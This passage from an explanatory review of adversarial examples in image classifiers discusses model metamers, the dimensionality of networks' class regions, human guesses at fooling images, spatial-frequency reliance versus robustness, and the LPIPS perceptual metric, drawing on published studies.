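| VGG16, adversarially trained, CIFAR-10 | 0% | 41% | 1% |

With the third term, nearly every network they tested scored close to zero. But they used LPIPS both to guide that search and to score its results, so some of the low scores may reflect weaknesses in the metric. People judged only images made without an added term, and they found the image closer to the target more often than LPIPS did. For the adversarially trained ResNet-50, they did so in 99.5% of cases, compared with 54% for LPIPS. Nanda and colleagues print examples that look nothing like their targets, even from adversarially trained networks. The effect is therefore probably real, but its size for human viewers is uncertain.

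The human score was near-perfect partly because the question was easy. An image can look more like an elephant than like random noise and still be hard to identify as an elephant. Feather and colleagues asked their viewers to do the harder task of identifying the image.

The right search depends on the claim being tested. The claim that people share all of a network's invariances covers every matching image, so one unrecognizable match refutes it, and the proper test is a search for such matches. Robust accuracy likewise counts an image as a failure if any allowed change makes the model misclassify it. But if every network fails, the test cannot show which is closest to people. Nanda and colleagues therefore recommend comparing networks using the search without an added term. This convention is reasonable, but even that search may find some kinds of match more easily than others. Feather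 and colleagues acknowledge that this could distort the differences they measured between networks.

With the plain search, Nanda and colleagues found that adversarial training helped most in networks with residual connections, which are shortcuts that carry a layer's input past it. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 and VGG16, which has no residual connections, resisted attack about equally well. But when people judged the images, ResNet-18 scored 96% and VGG16 scored 39%.

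### Searching for the most distant match

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) studies the choice of match. It introduced Stretch-and-Squeeze, a search that tries to make an image as different as possible from a reference image at one layer while keeping the response of a single later unit, such as the score for "cup", nearly the same. The search doesn't need gradients, which measure how each pixel affects the response. Instead, an evolutionary algorithm proposes lists of 4,096 numbers, an image generator turns each list into a picture, and the algorithm builds on the lists that best meet both goals.

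For an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the resulting images were further from their references than two ImageNet photographs typically are from each other. They were also further away than rotated, shifted or resized versions of the references, yet the most extreme of those versions changed the unit's response more. The unit's response to the resulting images still fell by 34% on average, so they match their references less closely than metamers do, and they have to match for only one unit rather than a whole layer.

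The search also showed which changes the units do not respond to. Maximizing the distance in pixels mostly altered brightness and contrast, maximizing it at a middle layer altered texture and colour, and maximizing it at a deep layer altered the object's pose or added further objects. Many of these images are easy to interpret, unlike late-layer metamers of standard networks, partly because the generator was trained on natural images and seldom produces noise. The generator therefore has an effect similar to the term favouring natural-looking images that Nanda and colleagues studied.

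Tausani and colleagues asked 25 people to sort such images into 12 categories. People recognized images from the adversarially trained network more often than images from the standard one, as in the metamer results. But the gap narrowed when the search maximized distance at deeper layers, because people recognized the adversarially trained network's images less often and the standard network's images more often. This form of adversarial training, which limits the total size of the change, seems to bring a network closer to people in the simple changes it ignores more than in the complex ones. Recognition did not decline in this way with training that limits the change to each pixel, but in that test only other networks judged the images.

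### From metamers to premise 3

For standard networks, unrecognizable metamers support premise 3, that models differ from people in what their representations keep and discard. If an image of an elephant and a patch of noise have almost the same representation at a late layer, replacing only the final layer will hardly help the network tell them apart, because the new layer would receive almost the same numbers for both.

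Engstrom and colleagues connected this more closely to ordinary adversarial examples by limiting how far their search could move the image from the starting photograph. In a standard network, a modest change was still enough to bring the image's representation in the second-to-last layer close to that of an unrelated target. In an adversarially trained network, they could do this only when the limit was far larger than the one used in training.

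Metamers reveal over-invariance, whereas most attacks exploit over-sensitivity, and a network can improve on one without improving equally on the other. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between resistance to attack and the recognizability of final-layer metamers ($\rho = 0.31$, $P = 0.099$). They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier. One smoothed images before reducing their resolution, and the other began with filters modelled on the brain's first visual area. Both resisted attack about equally well, but people recognized the first network's metamers far more often. Unrecognizable metamers are therefore poor evidence that the flaw behind them also makes a network vulnerable to small changes.

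Passing the test proves little, because a model that copied its input would also pass. No image except the photograph itself would match. The invertible network built by Jacobsen and colleagues would pass for the same reason at every layer before its final scores, although its decision used little of the information those layers kept.

It is also uncertain how much information the human brain discards. Feather and colleagues suggest that it may discard little. It might represent the spoken word and the speaker's voice along separate directions, and use only the first when the task is to name the word. If so, people and networks would differ in how they arrange information as well as in what they discard, and premise 3 would need rewording.

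Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, object that model metamers reveal human invariances only indirectly, and they use viewers' responses to search for those invariances directly. Their program changes a photograph along directions taken from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, using texture statistics from an early, a middle and a late layer. After each trial it makes the change larger or smaller, depending on whether the viewer could tell the two images apart. People were less sensitive to changes in early-layer statistics than to changes in late-layer ones, so Kamao and colleagues conclude that this network matches human vision worse at the early stage. Feather and colleagues found the opposite order because they tested whether people share the model's invariances, rather than whether the model shares people's. Early metamers pass that test easily because they are nearly copies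 of the photograph, but an early layer can still respond to differences that people miss, and adversarial examples depend on such differences.

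## Do adversarial examples show that a model has a different concept?

A standard network can classify an image as an elephant when people see only noise. It is tempting to conclude that the network's "elephant" is a different concept from ours. With cats as the example, the argument goes like this:

1. A concept determines which things fall under it, so two concepts that cover different things are different concepts.
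2. The network's label "cat" covers images that no person would call a cat.
3. The images that the network labels "cat" are the ones that fall under its concept of a cat.
4. So the network's concept of a cat is not ours.

The first step sets a strict standard, since two people who disagree about whether a particular stool is a chair would have different concepts of a chair. The argument is therefore more interesting if the model's concept differs greatly from ours. Experiments support the second step. The third is the most doubtful, because people sometimes mistake a fox for a cat at dusk, and nobody infers that their concept of a cat includes foxes.

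### Measuring a network's "cat"

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, try to measure how large the difference is. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class $c$ as the set of all images that the network assigns to that class with high confidence:

$$\text{PM} = \{x \in [0,1]^D \;:\; p(c \mid x) > p_0\}$$

Here $D$ is the number of pixel values (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image), and $p_0$ is usually 0.9. To find members of the set, they start from random noise and change the pixels step by step to raise the network's probability for "cat" until it passes 0.9. They repeat this up to a million times, starting from different noise each time.

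They then estimate how many dimensions these images occupy. Let $\lambda_j$ be the variance of the images along direction $j$, where a direction is a pattern of pixels that change together. The participation ratio is

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

If images vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is $3^2/3 = 3$. If the three variances are 100, 1 and 1, it is $102^2/10{,}002$, or about 1.04, because nearly all the variation lies in one direction.

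| Set of images | Pixel values | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs of one class | 3,072 | about 10 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust of 18 CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 |
| ImageNet photographs of one class | 150,528 | about 20 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 |
| CLIP, for prompts such as "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | over 135,000 |

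CLIP is trained to match images with captions and has no fixed list of labels, so Salvatore and colleagues collected images that CLIP scored at least 0.6 for similarity to a written prompt. The nonsense prompt "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" produced a set with about as many dimensions as the sets from meaningful prompts.

They call this mismatch "exponential misalignment" because the number of possible images grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Two choices in each of 10 independent directions give 1,024 combinations, and with 3,060 directions the number of combinations has more than 900 digits.

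### From dimension to vulnerability

Salvatore and colleagues use these figures to explain adversarial examples. If the network's "cat" region extends in almost every direction, a photograph of a dog is likely to be close to some image that the network confidently calls a cat. They illustrate this with a toy model in which the region is an ellipsoid with $d$ dimensions, placed at random among all possible images. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is approximately

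$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\frac{d}{6}} - R\right\}^2$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Each adds 1/6, the average squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. The second term is the square of the distance by which the image lies beyond the ellipsoid's surface in the other directions.

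For CIFAR-10, $D$ is 3,072, so the squared distance between two random images averages $3{,}072/6 = 512$. Salvatore and colleagues draw the radii at random between 6 and 30 so that the full-dimensional ellipsoid has about the volume they estimate for a standard network's region. This range makes $R$ about 19.3.

- With $d = 10$, the first term is about 510 and the second is zero, so the ellipsoid is hardly closer than another random image.
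- With $d = 3{,}060$, the first term is 2 and the second is $(22.6 - 19.3)^2$, or about 11, for a total of about 13.

For a full-dimensional ellipsoid, the formula gives a distance of about 11, but Salvatore and colleagues report about 50. The formula underestimates the distance because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere. A calculation that keeps the unequal radii gives roughly 50. Both distances are far smaller than the distance to a random image.

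The formula also shows that a region can have high dimension and still be far from most images when it extends only slightly in each direction. If $R$ were 1 instead of 19.3, raising $d$ from 10 to 3,060 would reduce the squared distance only from about 510 to 468. The participation ratio does not measure this extent, because multiplying all the variances by the same number leaves the ratio unchanged.

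Salvatore and colleagues therefore also measured how far their search had to move the noise. The squared distance was near zero for networks whose regions had the most dimensions and about 600 for those with the fewest. Searches that started from photographs covered slightly shorter distances but followed the same pattern. Across the 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have regions with fewer dimensions. Only the most robust networks produced images that people could recognize. One with a robust accuracy of 71% produced recognizable horses, dogs and deer. Its participation ratios for those classes were between 80 and 140.

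### Problems with the comparison

The figures of 10 and 20 for people come from photographs in a dataset, but people would recognize a cat in many other images. If a clear photograph of one cat filled a quarter of an ImageNet-sized image and random pixels filled the rest, people would still see the cat, and the participation ratio of all such images would be 112,896. If the cat varied too, the ratio would fall sharply, because the formula gives most weight to the directions with the most variance. So the ratio depends on both which images belong to a set and how researchers sample them.

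Starting the search from noise has a similar effect. Random noise varies equally in all 3,072 directions, so its participation ratio is 3,072. If a network needs only a slight change to classify the noise as a cat, the finished images will vary in almost as many directions as the noise did. A search that started from dog photographs and changed them equally little would return images with a ratio near 10, about the same as that of the photographs. The figure of 3,060 therefore partly repeats the finding that noise is close to the network's "cat" region. The link between dimension and distance from noise is also partly built into the method.

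The thresholds exclude many photographs of real cats. Robust networks typically give a probability of only 60% to 70% to photographs they classify correctly, so a threshold of 90% leaves out their ordinary examples. Standard networks often exceed 95% on photographs, so the same threshold requires more extreme images from robust networks than from standard ones, which could contribute to the difference in dimension between them. For CLIP, photographs typically reach a similarity of about 0.3 to a prompt such as "an image of a cat", well below the threshold of 0.6. A meaningless prompt also produces as many dimensions as a meaningful one, so the number of dimensions seems to reflect how CLIP processes images in general more than how it represents any one concept.

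The correlation across networks does not show that fewer dimensions cause robustness, because adversarial training could produce both. A network that keeps its answer fixed around each photograph must also keep its other classes at a distance. Salvatore and colleagues note that none of these networks was trained to reduce the dimension of its regions. Training networks to do that, and then attacking them, would be a better test. One of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43% with participation ratios between about 1,400 and 3,000, so a network can become fairly robust while its regions stay high-dimensional.

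Fewer dimensions would not guarantee a human concept either. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation matched those of photographs only slightly better than chance. Still, standard networks confidently classify as "cat" a great many images that look like noise to people. This simpler finding is not affected by these problems and does not require an estimate of dimension.

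### Mistakes and concepts

Even this finding leaves the third step of the argument open, because a system can make a mistake without having a different concept. Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence from performance. *Second-Order Systematicity of Associative Learning* defines competence as roughly what one can do under favourable conditions, and performance as what one does when other factors interfere. Someone whose view of a page is blocked cannot read it, but this doesn't show that they lack the ability to read.

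Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines. When a machine fails in a way that people do not, the failure may reflect a deep difference in ability or something more superficial. One of his reasons for caution, according to *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, is that people and machines are often given the same task in different ways.

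One such difference is that an image classifier has to choose a label from its list. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, point out that people can say a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. A classifier has no way to express this distinction. If it labels a golden blob "bagel", this may mean only that "bagel" fits better than the other labels.

High confidence does not by itself show that a model has a different concept, because a classifier's probabilities normally measure how a label's score compares with the other labels' scores, not how well the label fits the image. With two labels, for example, scores of 5 and 0 give the first label a probability of about 99%, and so do scores of 105 and 100.

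This defence does not work for CLIP, whose similarity score compares an image with one description, so labels do not compete. Salvatore and colleagues found images that look like noise but score at least 0.6 for "a photo of a cat", about twice what real photographs usually score for such a prompt. That threshold made CLIP's set a poor stand-in for "everything CLIP counts as a cat", but it also reveals a failure that a limited choice of labels cannot explain.

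### Guessing the machine's answer

If networks and people had entirely different concepts, people should be unable to guess why a network gives a strange answer. Zhou and Firestone tested this in eight experiments with 1,800 people. In most of the experiments, people guessed which label a network had given a picture. Many of the pictures were fooling images, meaningless patterns that a network confidently classifies as familiar objects.

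Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many people agreed with the machine more often than chance. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the machine on average.

| Task | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling image: the network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
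| Fooling image: the network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling image: guess the network's label out of 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling image: "What is this?", with the same 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
| Find the match for a label among eight images resembling television static | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digit: guess which of the nine wrong digits the network saw | 89% | 16% | 11% |
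| Photograph with an altered corner: the network's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 3D object with an altered surface: the network's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The two measures give very different impressions. With 48 labels, someone who agreed with the network on only two of 48 images counted as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that even blindfolded people would have scored about 45% on this measure. None of the 335 people who chose among 48 labels agreed with the network on half or more of the images.

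How often people agreed with the network also depended on the other labels they were offered. One fooling image shows a fluorescent orange curve, which the network classifies as a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy choice if the other labels have nothing to do with orange curves, but Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten images, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% of the time when they were chosen to fit the picture (chance was 25%). People seem to have used colours and simple shapes to rule out labels, whereas the network was more than 99% confident in its label with all 1,000 ImageNet labels available.

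Agreement also did not extend to every image with a given label. Dujmović and colleagues replaced the images with others that the network labeled the same way with equal confidence, but that people had rated the poorest examples. Agreement then fell below chance. The researchers also made new static-like images for two networks, and people did no better than chance on any of them. Some of the original images were good pictures of the labeled object, such as one of a chain-link fence.

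Zhou and Firestone expected people to be unable to decipher some attacks, such as the faint changes that make a network classify a panda as a gibbon. They argue that these attacks are weak evidence about concepts, because the limits of human eyesight could explain why people miss the changes. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail after changes that people see easily, such as a new colour or pose. The limits of human eyesight cannot explain why a network misclassifies a familiar object seen from an unusual angle.

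The experiments show that people can see some of what leads a network to its answer, but they don't show that people and networks sort images into the same categories.

### Changes that sway people

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* discusses "anthropofabulation", the bias of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated idea of what humans can do. If adversarial changes can also mislead people, a network's errors are weaker evidence that its concepts differ from human ones.

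Elsayed and colleagues designed their alterations to have a good chance of working on people. Each had to fool ten networks at once, some of which had an added layer that blurred the image away from the centre, much as the eye does. In one test, neither available answer was correct. A participant might briefly see an aeroplane altered to make the networks classify it as a dog, then have to choose between "cat" and "dog". The 38 participants chose the targeted answer more than half the time for each of the three pairs of categories tested. A general loss of image quality would not favour one wrong answer over the other.

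When the correct answer was available, the alterations also caused more errors than the same patterns turned upside down. The increase in the error rate was modest, between 4 and 9 percentage points according to Veerabadran and colleagues, who report the same experiment. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on two networks that were not used to design them.

In their most informative experiment without a time limit, Veerabadran and colleagues altered two copies of a photograph, such as one of an omelette, towards different categories. In some blocks of trials they asked people which copy looked more like the first category, and in others which looked more like the second. People's choices changed with the question, so they were not simply picking the clearer or more distorted image each time. However, which omelette looks more like a cat is a strange question, and people may have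 interpreted it in different ways.

With changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, people chose in line with the alteration 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that was not used to create the images did so 85.3% of the time. When people had to name the object in a single altered image, they made few errors even with changes of up to 16 steps. So people and networks respond to some of the same patterns, but the patterns influence people only slightly, and mostly when the rest of the image gives them little basis for choosing. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would use such patterns to categorize things if they could recognize them.

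The results with brief viewing fit Firestone's distinction well. In the tests by Elsayed and colleagues, people who saw one altered image of a spider for a fraction of a second often mistook it for a snake, but this doesn't mean that they had a different concept of a snake. Given more time, people generally classified the altered images correctly, so the short viewing time had caused many of the errors.

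Extra time makes no difference to a network that passes information forwards once, so researchers need another way to find out what it can do under better conditions. They can check whether the network still holds the information it needs. The invertible network built by Jacobsen and colleagues did. Its unused outputs were enough to identify nearly every digit, so its errors came from how it made its decision. Late-layer metamers suggest a deeper failure in standard networks. By the late layers, the information that separates an elephant from some patches of noise is almost gone, so a better choice of labels would not fix the problem.

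## Spatial frequency: do models rely on detail that people do not use?

Late-layer metamers show that standard networks discard information that people use to recognize objects. Networks may also use information that people ignore. If so, an attacker could change that information without anyone noticing. Researchers have most often looked for this information in fine image detail.

### One picture, split in two

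The Fourier transform is a mathematical operation that rewrites a grey photograph as a sum of striped patterns whose brightness rises and falls smoothly. Each pattern has a direction, a strength, a position and a spatial frequency, which is the number of cycles, or times the brightness rises and falls, across the image. A pattern with 2 cycles per image has two broad bright stripes. In a photograph 224 pixels wide, the finest possible pattern has 112 cycles, with bright and dark pixels alternating.

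The low-frequency patterns add up to a blurred cat, with a head, a body and a few light and dark patches. The high-frequency patterns add up to a faint picture of whiskers, fur and sharp edges. Adding the two pictures together gives back the photograph. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, write the split as

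$$z = \mathcal{F}(x), \qquad x_l = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z_l), \qquad x_h = \mathcal{F}^{-1}(z_h)$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the Fourier transform and $\mathcal{F}^{-1}$ is its inverse. The part $z_l$ contains the patterns up to a chosen frequency, and $z_h$ contains the rest.

They hypothesize that people recognize objects from $x_l$, while networks also learn to use $x_h$ because some fine detail helps predict the labels. Attacks then exploit the detail that only networks use. Suppose a photograph of a cat and its blurred version look the same to people, but a network calls the blurred one a frog. If an attacker may change the image by more than the distance between the two versions, the network cannot be both correct and robust on this photograph.

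Networks can use such detail. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained a network that correctly classified about half of ImageNet's test images from high-frequency parts that are nearly invisible to people. Wang and colleagues print eight CIFAR-10 pictures that a network classified correctly from the original and from the high-frequency part ($x_h$) alone, but misclassified from the low-frequency part ($x_l$), which looks almost the same as the original. They selected these pictures, so the examples don't show how common the effect is.

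Wang and colleagues also tried to make a trained network more robust by smoothing the filters in its first layer, so that they responded less to fine detail. Under a strong attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.03 on a scale of 0 to 1, accuracy rose from 0.3% to 8.6%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 85.6% to 63.1%. Adversarial training reached 40.3% under the same attack and 70.7% on clean images. Making the network less sensitive to fine detail therefore gave only a small part of the protection that adversarial training gives.

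### Attacks that leave fine detail alone

Yin and colleagues tested which frequencies disrupt a network by adding striped patterns of different frequencies to test images, one at a time and always at the same strength. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but increased them at the lowest. Ordinary distortions showed the same trade-off. After adversarial training, accuracy rose from 56.8% to 80.2% on images blurred as if by frosted glass, which mainly affects fine detail, but fell from 90.0% to 72.6% on images with simulated fog, which mainly affects low frequencies.

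The changes that fooled the ordinary network contained more high-frequency detail than natural images do, as the hypothesis predicts. Several researchers had already proposed defending networks by removing such detail, for example with JPEG compression. Yin and colleagues explain that this fails because the network is sensitive at nearly every frequency, so an attacker restricted to coarser patterns will still find errors.

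In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) attacked ImageNet networks by changing only the lowest-frequency components of each image, about 18% of the total. An adversarially trained network was about as vulnerable to these attacks as an undefended one, and the four best defences from a 2017 competition added almost no protection. Attacks restricted to middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies were generally less effective. The adversarially trained network seems to have learned to resist mainly fine-grained changes.

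These low-frequency changes were visible to people at the competition's limit of 16 steps out of 255, so they are weaker evidence about changes that people cannot see. *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) describes an attack on Google Cloud Vision, an online image-labelling service. The attack changed the top label for a photograph of a dog from its breed to "close-up" without perceptibly changing the photograph. But "close-up" can be a correct description of a photograph of a dog, so this example doesn't clearly show a mistake.

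The frequencies at which networks are vulnerable also depend on the training images. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2021) found large differences between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and those trained on datasets derived from ImageNet, and concluded that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that CIFAR-10 networks are sensitive to changes at both high and low frequencies, while networks trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, are much more vulnerable at low frequencies.

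### Measuring the band that people use

Wang and colleagues assumed that people rely on low frequencies. Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023), in *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, measured which frequencies people use and compared 14 people with 76 networks. Their method, critical-band masking, comes from hearing research. It covers frequencies with noise to find which ones an observer depends on.

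1. Turn a photograph grey and reduce its contrast to 20%, which leaves room to add noise.
2. Make random noise that contains only a narrow band of frequencies. Each band is one octave wide, which means that its highest frequency is twice its lowest.
3. Add the noise to the photograph and ask the person or network to choose one of 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle.
4. Repeat this with seven bands and four strengths of noise, and find the strength in each band at which accuracy falls to 50%.
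5. Plot sensitivity to noise against frequency and fit a bell-shaped curve. The width of the curve at half its height is the width of the observer's "channel".

If even strong noise in a band leaves accuracy high, the observer doesn't need that band. People had unlimited time, and their channel was 1.00 octave wide, from roughly 28 to 56 cycles per image. This middle range is finer than the broad shapes of the blurred cat and coarser than its finest fur. The networks' channels ranged from 2.30 octaves for a transformer called ViT-B to 5.98 for an adversarially trained ResNet-50. Noise therefore disrupted every network at frequencies where it hardly affected people.

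This supports the claim that networks rely on a wider range of frequencies than people do, although the exact human band depends on the method. Subramanian and colleagues note that removing frequencies from an image and covering those frequencies with noise give different results for people.

They then compared the channels with shape bias, the tendency to name an object by its shape when its texture suggests something else. If an image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, people nearly always answer "cat", while many networks answer "elephant". Networks with narrower channels had more shape bias. Width alone accounted for 29% of the variation between networks, and width, centre and peak sensitivity together for 51%.

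If attacks exploit the surplus frequencies, networks with narrower channels should also be harder to attack. Across all 76 networks, Subramanian and colleagues found no significant relationship between channel width and accuracy under attack. Among adversarially trained networks, those with wider channels were more robust, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. The three channel properties accounted for 66% of the variation in robustness within this group. Adversarial training, the best-known defence, thus made networks harder to fool while making them less like people in the frequencies they depend on.

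One possible explanation is the low contrast of the test images. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier result on CIFAR-10 in which adversarial training reduced accuracy on images with the most severe loss of contrast from 85.66% to 55.29%. If a network already classifies low-contrast images poorly, a little noise in any band is enough to push its accuracy below 50%, which would make its channel look wide. Masking also uses random noise, whereas an attacker looks for the worst pattern. A network can therefore become more sensitive to random noise in some bands and still become harder to attack.

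Earlier work found that adversarial training increases shape bias, and Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023) examined this finding in several kinds of network in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*. Yet adversarial training also widens the spatial-frequency channel, and networks with wider channels generally tend to have less shape bias. The correlation across networks is therefore a poor guide to what a change in training will do.

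### Giving networks the human band

Subramanian and colleagues still suggested that narrowing a network's channel might make it more robust, and called for experiments to test whether the link is causal. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*. They started with networks that had become more robust by learning to match recordings of human brain activity while learning to classify images.

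To see which frequencies each network relied on, they attacked it and measured how much of each successful change fell into each octave. The more robust networks had a larger share of the change in the human band (rank correlation 0.98, where 1 is perfect agreement). These networks also had a larger share below 3.5 cycles per image (0.87) and a smaller share in the finest octave, from 56 to 112 cycles (−0.81).

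If the human band caused the robustness, training a network to rely on that band should have a similar effect. Shao and colleagues trained new networks without brain recordings and altered 30% or 50% of the training images. They left the striped patterns in the chosen band intact and shifted those outside it to random positions, which destroys the shapes that the shifted patterns form but keeps the strength of each pattern. The test images were altered only by the attack.

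| Frequencies left intact in the altered training images | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| The human band | Lower, and lower still when more images were altered |
| Below 3.5 cycles per image | About the same or slightly higher |
| A broader low range that includes part of the human band | About the same or slightly higher |
| The human band in some images, below 3.5 cycles in others | Lower |
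| Everything except the human band | Lower |
| Everything except the range below 3.5 cycles | Lower still |

The training shifted the networks towards the intended bands, so a failed manipulation cannot explain the result. Compared with the brain-trained networks, those trained towards low frequencies shifted much further but gained less robustness, and their representations remained far less similar to brain activity. A conference abstract on the same project, *Low Spatial Frequency and the Human Channel Biases Emerge* (2026), states that none of the imposed biases improved robustness, but the full paper accepts a modest contribution from low frequencies.

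Shao and colleagues tested only one small architecture, ResNet-18, and 50 categories. They changed what the whole network saw during training, whereas individual neurons in the brain respond to different frequencies, partly because of how they are connected. Building frequency preferences into the network's design might work better. Shao and colleagues cite earlier work in which a fixed blurring layer in front of a network improved robustness, but such a layer also changes the gradients that an attacker follows, so some of the improvement may only mean that the attack worked less well.

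### Blur makes mistakes more human

Frequency has a clearer effect on the mistakes that networks make without an attacker. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) tested a large CLIP model on blurred images without retraining it. The images also had ordinary distortions such as noise or inverted colours, and people had seen them unblurred for 200 milliseconds.

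| | CLIP model, no blur | CLIP model, with blur | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people about which images are hard (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| Shape bias | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Accuracy | 78% | 72% | 72% |

Wolff and colleagues attribute the gain to the limits of human eyesight, because people are much less sensitive to fine detail when they see a picture only briefly. They used the same idea to reinterpret an earlier result, in which the image generator Imagen made unusually human-like mistakes when used as a classifier. Other researchers had credited Imagen's training to generate images, but Imagen also shrinks each picture to 64 by 64 pixels first, which removes fine detail. Shrinking pictures in the same way made the CLIP model agree with people more than Imagen did.

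*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) describes networks trained on images that imitate how a child's vision develops. Blur during training had a smaller effect here. Imitating only the gradual sharpening of sight raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.41, while imitating the development of contrast sensitivity had a much larger effect.

A model that makes more human-like mistakes does not necessarily resist attack better. An attacker who knows about the blur can look for coarse patterns that survive it, as attackers can with JPEG compression. More shape bias does not always help even with ordinary distortions. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) cites a training method that increased shape bias without making networks more robust to such distortions.

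### Cause or by-product?

The evidence favours the view that a shift towards low frequencies is mostly a by-product of adversarial robustness, though low frequencies may also make a small causal contribution. The near-perfect correlation that Shao and colleagues found could arise even if robustness came first. Once a network withstands small changes to fine detail, a successful attack has to use coarser patterns, so more of the change is at lower frequencies. Yin and colleagues saw this shift after adversarial training, when the changes that still fooled the network had a mix of frequencies much like that of natural images.

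The training images also influence which frequencies a network responds to. Godfrey, Bishoff and colleagues (2022) argue in *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs*, using theory and experiments, that convolutional networks are sensitive to low frequencies because natural images have most of their power at low and middle frequencies. A network could therefore respond to frequencies similar to those people use without learning to ignore the changes that people ignore.

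A frequency band specifies how fine a pattern is, but many different patterns fit within the same band. Shao and colleagues suggest that their training taught networks which frequencies to use but not which patterns to use within them. An experiment by Yin and colleagues illustrates the difference. They trained a network on images with random noise that had the same strength as simulated fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency stripes, but its accuracy in the densest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%.

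## Measuring distance as people see it: perceptual metrics in attack and defence

A frequency limit restricts how fine a change to an image may be, and a pixel limit restricts how far the pixel values may move. A defender would rather restrict how different the image looks, and pixel distance is a poor guide to that. Suppose a photograph shows a shirt with black and white stripes, each four pixels wide, where black is 0 and white is 1. Moving the stripes sideways by four pixels changes every pixel on the shirt by 1, because black and white swap. Blurring the stripes until the shirt is an even grey changes every pixel by only 0.5. The Euclidean distance from the original (the square root of the summed squared changes) is therefore twice as large for the moved stripes as for the grey shirt. People would say the grey shirt looks more different, since the moved stripes still look like the same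 shirt.

A pixel limit that allows the harmless shift also allows the blur, the same trade-off as with the specks and the altered 3. A perceptual metric is meant to place the shifted stripes close to the original and the blurred grey shirt further away.

### LPIPS: comparing activations instead of pixels

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS). LPIPS compares two images by the activations they produce inside a trained network, such as AlexNet.

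1. Run both images through the network and record the activations at several layers. At each position in the image, a layer outputs one number per channel, and each channel responds to a different pattern.
2. At each position, scale the list of channel numbers to length 1, so that only their proportions matter.
3. Subtract one image's list from the other's, multiply each channel's difference by a weight, square the results and add them up.
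4. Average over all positions in the layer, then add the layers together.

As a formula, the distance between an image $x$ and a distorted version $x_0$ is

$$d(x, x_0) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l} \sum_{h,w} \lVert w_l \odot (\hat{y}^l_{hw} - \hat{y}^l_{0hw}) \rVert_2^2$$

Here $\hat{y}^l_{hw}$ and $\hat{y}^l_{0hw}$ are the scaled lists for the two images at layer $l$ and position $(h,w)$. $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width, $w_l$ contains the channel weights, and $\odot$ multiplies channel by channel.

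The weights come from human judgments. Zhang and colleagues showed people a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and two distorted versions of it, and asked which version was closer to the original. The distortions included blur, noise, shifts, colour changes and compression, as well as the flawed outputs of 96 image-restoring networks. Training adjusted the weights so that a small extra network could predict people's choices from the two distances. The classifier stayed fixed, so training the VGG version meant fitting 1,472 weights.

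Across six test sets, pixel distance agreed with 63.2% of people's choices, and three classifiers agreed with 67.0% to 68.9% before any fitting. Guessing would give 50%. People agreed with each other 73.9% of the time, but a metric can score higher than that. If four out of five people prefer one patch, a metric that picks it scores 80%, while a person who has an 80% chance of picking it would score 68% on average ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$).

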